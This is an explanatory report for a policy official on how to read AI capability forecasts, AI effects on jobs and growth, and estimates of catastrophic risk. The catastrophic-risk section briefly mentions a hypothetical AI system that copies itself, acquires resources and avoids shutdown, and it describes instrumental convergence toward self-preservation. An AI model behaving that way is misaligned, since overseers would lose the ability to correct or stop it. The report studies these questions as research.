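In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

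On LEAP, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. He also notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

*AI 2027* also did well. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, though the people who wrote the scenario made that estimate. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI is speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later.

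In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI assistants by 2026 and US restrictions on chip sales to China, though he dated the restrictions two years too late. He wrongly predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet along political lines, and he expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He told Collier that he got lucky with some of the exact years.

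How accurate company leaders look depends heavily on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, lists five settled predictions, only one of which had come true by September. The misses include predictions by Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The site picks the "loudest" claims, which are probably less accurate than average, and five results are too few to rank anyone. It is also stricter about timing, counting a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss even though it may fall within Todd's allowance. That allowance is less useful for long forecasts than for short ones, because an official who applied it to a five-year forecast would have to plan for anything from five to 15 years.

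Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that everyone had forecast progress that was too slow supports a view he already held. He does publish his own mistakes, including giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a major maths problem of this kind by the end of 2027, but in nearly all of them he was too cautious.

Company leaders see unreleased models and also decide when to release them, which gives them some control over whether their predictions come true. Their employees are optimistic too. Anthropic's own survey, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of its staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Inside knowledge could explain the gap, but so could hiring, since people who already expect major advances from AI are more likely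 to take a job there.

Todd's scoring provides much less evidence about AI's effects on society. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there have been none. The evidence gives an official a reason to take company leaders seriously on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, but not to adopt their views on how soon those abilities will change the economy.

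An official should also be careful when many forecasters change their dates at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several people who revised their views in November after METR's report on Anthropic. If METR's estimate is wrong, most of those revisions are wrong too.

### Can an AI system make the forecast?

AI forecasting systems search for news and data, run one or more language models on a question, and combine the results into a probability. They are much cheaper than human forecasters. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

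It is disputed whether the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports results on questions generated from data series such as share prices and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, made by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The test failed to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The institute also has to extrapolate from superforecasters' predictions that it last collected in 2024.

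In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. The 2024 superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and they seldom updated their forecasts. Some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are easy to answer from data. An older model's forecasts also had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it had seen. If newer systems also rely on market prices, they will be less useful to officials, whose questions rarely have a market.

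A tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026 avoids some of these problems, because its ten professional forecasters made new predictions that the bots could not see. On 99 shared questions, a team of the best bots finished 1.25 points behind the professionals on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the bots were 20 points behind. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals always win "by a large margin" is therefore out of date, although nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

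Rankings against the public are easy to misread. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 people in an open contest, but also 33rd out of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

The best AI systems are about as good as very skilled people at forecasting ordinary questions about the next few months. The official's questions are harder. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think the systems are still behind the top superforecasters.

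Even a good conditional forecast may not tell an official what a policy would do. If governments expand their testing teams because AI incidents are rising, a forecasting system could correctly predict more incidents after an expansion without showing whether the expansion helps. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

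AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He says that they have underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single miss.

Officials may find it more helpful to learn what would change the forecasters' minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a pilot study of whether six years of AI progress could soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. An official who can't choose between the two groups can watch for that milestone.

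### What to ask about any capability forecast

The official could put these questions to the people behind both of her briefs, and to anyone else who offers her a date:

- What event would make the forecast come true, and who decides whether it has happened? The AI Futures Project is predicting something that could happen inside one company. The LEAP panel is predicting that most of its own members will agree about a product on sale.
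- When did people give their answers, and what has AI done since then?
- Is the year a median, the most likely path or one end of a range, and how wide is the range?
- Which assumption moves the date most? For the AI Futures Project, she could ask what date follows if progress at Anthropic is 1.3 times as fast as in the past, and what date follows if it is three times as fast.
- What date would she get by extending the measured trend, and why does the forecaster depart from it?
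- How accurate were this group's earlier forecasts, over how many questions, and who chose and scored them?
- What should she expect to see by next summer if the forecast is right, and what result would make the forecaster change it? If the forecaster can't name one, she will have no way to tell in a year's time whether her budget needs to change.

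## How should an official read forecasts of jobs and growth?

The jobs brief on the official's desk shows US employment down 4% in 2035. A forecaster has to make a chain of assumptions about employers, customers and workers to get from "AI can do this task" to a number like that. Many of the figures that reach officials include only the first assumption in that chain.

### From a task to a job

Economists call a task exposed if AI could do it or speed it up a lot. In a widely used measure, Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time the task takes. This doesn't measure whether anyone would pay to use AI for the task or what would happen to the worker.

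Suppose a country has 100,000 translators. All the figures below are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could take over tasks that fill 60% of their time | 40,000 |
| Cost | AI is cheaper than a person for two-thirds of that time | 60,000 |
| Adoption | Employers of half the translators use it by the target date | 80,000 |
| Demand | Customers order 10% more translation because it is cheaper | 88,000 |
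| New work | Preparing texts for AI and checking its output creates 4,000 jobs | 92,000 |

A journalist could use the first row to write that AI threatens 60,000 translators. The last row gives a loss of 8,000 jobs, which employers might reach over a few years by not replacing retirees. The result depends heavily on demand. If customers ordered 25% more translation, the country would need as many translators as before, even without the new work. Demand for translation could grow that much, but few people would file more tax returns because accountants got cheaper. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) argues that almost all economic studies of AI focus on its potential to raise productivity and few address what the extra productivity will be for.

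In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs (range six to 16 million). They attribute these moves to broader structural trends as well as AI and other automation, and they think the economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces. The headline of Gonzalez's *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (2026), published the same day, gives the same figure but leaves out the range, the other causes and the new jobs. A week earlier, Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) covered three scenarios from Anthropic. Its headline seems to come from the most extreme one, in which 18% of "cognitive" workers are unemployed.

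### What happened to the 47%?

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to rate 702 occupations. Each occupation got a single rating, so the estimate didn't account for differences in the work that, for example, individual bookkeepers do.

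In 2016, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn reassessed those ratings using survey data on what individual workers do. People with the same job title did quite different things, often including work with other people that is hard to automate. By this method, only 9% of US jobs were at high risk. Both teams set the threshold for high risk at a 70% chance of automation, so most of the gap between their estimates comes from rating jobs by their tasks instead of their titles.

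US employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. This does not refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what computers could technically do and did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost. But anyone who planned for the loss of half of all jobs was badly wrong. Frey and Osborne's list of occupations is also out of date, since it gave writers and software developers about a 4% chance of automation and language models now do a good deal of the work of both.

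### One formula, two very different answers

Growth forecasts depend on similar steps. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published an estimate in 2024 that anyone can redo on a calculator. He wanted AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

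Acemoglu treated about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, as exposed to AI. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it worth automating 23% of those within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with people doing professional writing and customer support pointed to savings of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The gain is then 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn.

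Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula and got a much higher estimate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on adoption and on how many tasks firms can profitably automate. The right-hand column below shows how a result in that range can arise, though it does not use their inputs.

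| Input | Acemoglu | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 50% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 80% |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 40% |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 5.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.56 points |

Eloundou and colleagues find that roughly 50% of tasks are exposed to AI if they count software built around the model. Using that figure multiplies the projected gain by 2.5, and assuming the higher share of exposed tasks worth automating multiplies it by about 3.5. Together, the two changes make the gain nearly nine times as large, although AI saves no more on any single task than Acemoglu assumed. With a saving of 14.4%, a gain of 1.3 points a year, the top of the range, would require AI to affect about 96% of all tasks. An official given that figure should ask what else it assumes.

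Acemoglu's calculation also has no term for AI automating the production of new ideas, and Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless that happens. Acemoglu's three inputs describe the AI of 2022 and 2023, and better, cheaper models could raise all of them.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gives a higher estimate. At a public discussion at Harvard in September, he said that current models, used as they are now, could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points (Zhao, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, 2026). Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it also rises when firms invest more, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's. The estimate relies on data from users of Anthropic's models, who presumably bring them the tasks that AI is good at.

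Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from their units. Karger and colleagues cite a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year. Although 1.5% and 1.3 points look similar, the first is a total and the second is an annual gain that compounds to about 14% over ten years.

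### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues also ran their own survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the survey. It took about eight hours to complete, and only 3% of the experts invited did so. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known people that the researchers had approached.

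Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, whether or not firms are using it:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
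- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average the economists gave these a 39%, 47% and 14% chance. The table shows their median forecasts for the US. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

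| | If slow | If rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | about 59% | 61% |
| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 55% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The unemployment rate hardly moves in these forecasts, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. An official who watched only that rate could miss most of the change.

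Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would mean around 10 million fewer jobs. They apply the gap between 59.2% and 55% to about 270 million adults and round down. The figure is for 2050, in a scenario that the economists gave a one-in-seven chance, and a headline could easily leave out both conditions.

Many readers will find 3.3% growth surprisingly low for a world where machines outperform people at most tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists argued that power plants and data centres take years to build, that firms are slow to adopt new tools, and that an ageing population and trade wars would offset some of the gain. Those who forecast the most growth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs. The medians are also very uncertain. The economists' 80% range for 2050, if progress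 is rapid, runs from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for participation.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham, an economist, compared published growth forecasts in 2025 and concluded that the dispute is about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting the variation in their economists' forecasts into parts. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how capable AI will be. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 40% and disagreement about its capabilities for 0.2%.

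The 0.3% is partly due to how little these economists think capability matters. They expect growth to be only about one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so an economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 30% would add only about 0.2 points to a growth forecast. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring 20% growth, the same change would add more than three points. The result therefore probably holds for disagreements among economists but may not for those between economists and AI companies. Karger and colleagues also admit that two people may imagine different things when they read the rapid scenario, and that their method would count some of that difference as disagreement about the economy.

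Their view has some further support. In February 2026 a different panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, yet its economic forecasts were almost the same. Expectations have kept rising since then. The Forecasting Research Institute found that by spring its experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

### A survey of the public and of Anthropic's staff

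Anthropic's survey, by Sacher and colleagues, compares US adults with the company's employees. Neither group was chosen for knowledge of economics, and Anthropic both ran the staff poll and published the results. The figures here come from a Korean summary, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In August 2026, 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions. On average, US workers expect AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expect 75%. Among people who use AI at work, 26% of US adults and 59% of staff say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less.

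In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The researchers infer that the two groups share a theory of the labour market but differ in their experience of AI. This seems to support Cunningham, but it does not rule out Karger and colleagues' finding, because the survey compares different people from the ones they studied.

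Anthropic then fed each person's answers into its own economic model. The median US adult's answers imply growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's imply 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the gap. Everyone's answers go through the same model, so the gap can't reflect disagreements about how the economy works that the questions didn't cover. The growth rates are also the model's output, not the respondents' own predictions. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast was 2.4% a year up to 2030. The samples and dates differ, but much of the difference between 2.4% and 5.4% probably comes from the model.

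Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets anyone try other assumptions in the same model. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range until growth reaches about twice the normal rate. In scenarios with growth faster than any in history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. Anthropic's most extreme scenario has growth of 15.4% a year, but *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that US GDP in that scenario rises from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $44.4 trillion in January 2030. That is an average of 9.4% a year, so 15.4% is presumably the rate near the end.

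### Why neither side persuades the other

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that economists mostly expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3% a year, while technologists expect much more, possibly as much as 30%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster at first gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. The organisers rewarded people for explaining their reasons and for predicting the other group's answers, but by the end the superforecasters had gone down to 2.5% and the experts had not moved. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours each on one another's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

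The author, a sceptic about explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. One recent economic model produces growth above 20% under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts those assumptions. People fall back on beliefs they formed over a lifetime, from evidence that mostly had nothing to do with AI. Two groups can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely. Suppose the experts and the superforecasters both saw evidence that was twice as likely if the world was heading for explosive growth than if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the experts' probability of explosive growth should rise from 25% to 40%, and the superforecasters' from 2.5% to about 5%.

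I would add one qualification to this account.

The two camps make different predictions about the next few years as well as about 2100, so ordinary economic statistics should eventually strongly support one of them.

### What the late-2026 data can't separate

So far the statistics fit both. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people instead of laying workers off. Unlike the 700,000, which is a count of jobs, the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

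The study names AI as a possible cause. But interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would reduce white-collar hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared. When the decline began in April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had reorganised around it, so AI is unlikely to explain the start of the decline, though it may have contributed since.

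Data on young workers are more suggestive. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates whose degrees are most exposed to AI. The Stanford researchers mentioned in the official's brief found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, with little effect on older workers. If AI were the cause, we would expect larger falls at firms that use it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. This is evidence against the simple explanation that AI is replacing young workers, though the Danish data cover only the early years.

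GDP is just as hard to read, because spending on building data centres counts towards it even if the finished centres turn out to be useless. Productivity is a better sign of whether AI makes work more efficient, and Zhao reports that total factor productivity (TFP) has not risen markedly. A sceptic would expect that, but so would McCrory, who argues that firms must first pay to reorganise their data and their work, and that the gains come later. Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who debated these questions with McCrory in September, added that the parts of the economy AI has not automated may limit how far growth can accelerate. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* also warns that standard labour data can struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies.

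### What to ask about a labour forecast

Before the official uses her jobs brief to set the retraining budget, she could ask its authors:

- Does the number count tasks that AI could do, jobs that employers will cut, or people still out of work after others have found new jobs?
- What is the comparison? A 4% fall from today's employment is different from a 4% fall relative to a world without AI, because an ageing population would reduce employment anyway.
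- How capable is AI in this forecast, how likely is that, and what would the number be if progress were slow?
- What share of the exposed tasks do employers automate, and by what date? What happens to the result if that share is half as large?
- How much extra demand and new work does the forecast include, and what is the evidence for it?
- Is a growth figure a yearly average, the rate in the final year, or a total?
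- Which workers lose their jobs, and where could they go? Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining, which matters more for her budget than the national total.
- Which published statistic should move first if the forecast is right? If the answer is graduate hiring, she can check it within a year, long before any effect shows up in the unemployment rate.

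## What can an official do with estimates of catastrophic risk?

The official can check a forecast of graduate hiring within a year, but she can't use any statistic to check an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Writers on AI often call such an estimate a "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing one, and that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses by well-known researchers that range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%.

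### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get more careful estimates. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not reward anyone for being right about extinction, so they paid for persuasive explanations and for correct predictions of other participants' forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes the second method, called reciprocal scoring. It is meant to encourage forecasters to work out the right answer when they have no better way to predict what other careful people will say. If participants can guess one another's biases, the bonus rewards them for doing that instead.

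| Risk from AI by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity killed within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

These figures are easy to confuse with others from the same tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median expert estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, but that covers every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases.

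Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the groups' failure to converge would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

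Who took part matters too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea of catastrophe. The wording of the question can also change the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds ("1 in...") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. The institute's staff expect a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but it could still be large.

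### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore designed its follow-up as an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to identify why they disagree and what evidence would settle it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% and 11 whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

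The project ran through April and May 2023. Participants earned an hourly wage for reading, debating online and meeting an opponent by video every two weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

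| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even the small movement in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A very strict definition of catastrophe explains some of the result. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's rose to 32%.

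Adversarial collaborations often fail to change an opponent's mind. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants also searched for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

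That number is so small because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% comes to 25%. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.12% can see at most a 12% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%.

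The groups were closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected that in 2450. The sceptics' starting assumption was that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

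### Are the experts arguing about facts, values or something else?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the dispute in interviews on a popular technology podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

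Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise in most of the arguments. Still, the result fits that of the adversarial collaboration, where people also argued mostly about how the world works.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many experts who doubt catastrophic risk don't know the arguments for it. Of 111 AI experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field describes two clusters of experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents said whether they agreed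 with statements and did not give probabilities, and only about 10% of those invited replied.

Ignorance probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions hardly changed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read far more than that. Unfamiliarity does not explain why people who have studied the subject still disagree, though it may explain why a typical machine learning researcher dismisses it.

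### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should set these estimates aside. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state that limits what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a probability is not a reason. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone sensible would ask for the evidence.

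They see three ways a forecaster could answer. One is to point to similar past events, as insurers do when they price a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to rely on a theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters have no comparable records or theory for AI.

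That leaves personal judgement, for which Narayanan and Kapoor point to the tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the reasons they wrote down were much like anyone else's speculation. A forecaster's good record is also little evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of ordinary events, it would take on the order of a trillion questions before the first could be expected to get the better Brier score.

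They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to forecast it. An official who multiplies even a 1% risk by billions of lives will reach drastic conclusions, so an overestimate could do great harm. They want governments to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

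Much of this is persuasive, but the point about records is overstated. The trillion depends on giving the two forecasters different questions, so that luck affects them differently. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, the number would fall to roughly 800, assuming the events were independent. That is a lot of work, but a patient institute could do it. Even then, skill at forecasting rare floods and bank failures might not carry over to forecasting human extinction.

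### Does refusing a number help?

Whatever the official decides puts a limit on what she can consistently believe about the risk. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would remove a hundredth of the risk, and the government values the harm at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if

risk × 0.01 × $100 trillion > $1 billion,

which is true whenever the risk is above 0.1%. If she rejects it as too expensive, she is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not she ever writes down a figure. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration would approve the measure. If it cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 1% and they would disagree.

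Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that she may have other grounds for refusing, such as the rights of the people the policy would burden. That is a fair argument about who has to justify what, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

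Numbers also make it easier to find out where people disagree. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that published probabilities are a useful starting point even if both groups are wrong, because critics can then say what the groups missed. Asking why one group said 20% and the other 0.12% revealed specific disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. An official can commission research on some of these questions without believing either figure.

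### Is the answer 10% or 1.7%?

A minister who receives two estimates will probably ask for a single number. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is to take the average, which for 20% and 0.12% is about 10%.

Another common rule is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and 0.12% is about 0.0012. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The two rules start from the same forecasts and give answers that differ by a factor of six. The makeup of the panel matters as well:

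| Panel | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 10% | 1.7% |
| Three sceptics for each concerned member | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| Three concerned members for each sceptic | 15% | 6.2% |

The average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the sceptics had said 0.00012%, a thousand times lower, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about 0.05%. The geometric mean treats a move from 0.1% to 0.01% as about as important as a move from 10% to 1%, and a single estimate of 0% makes the whole panel's estimate zero. A median avoids that last problem, and it did well on the tournament's scored questions. But the median of all 22 people here is 2.2%, a position that nobody in the study held. It is halfway between the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group.

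An average is defensible if the official thinks one group is right about the world and the other is wrong, but she can't tell which. If each has an even chance of being right, the risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, which is the average. The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone is reading the same evidence with some error, and the errors are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. Also, if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, so she gets the same result whether she pools before or after the news, which isn't true of averaging the probabilities.

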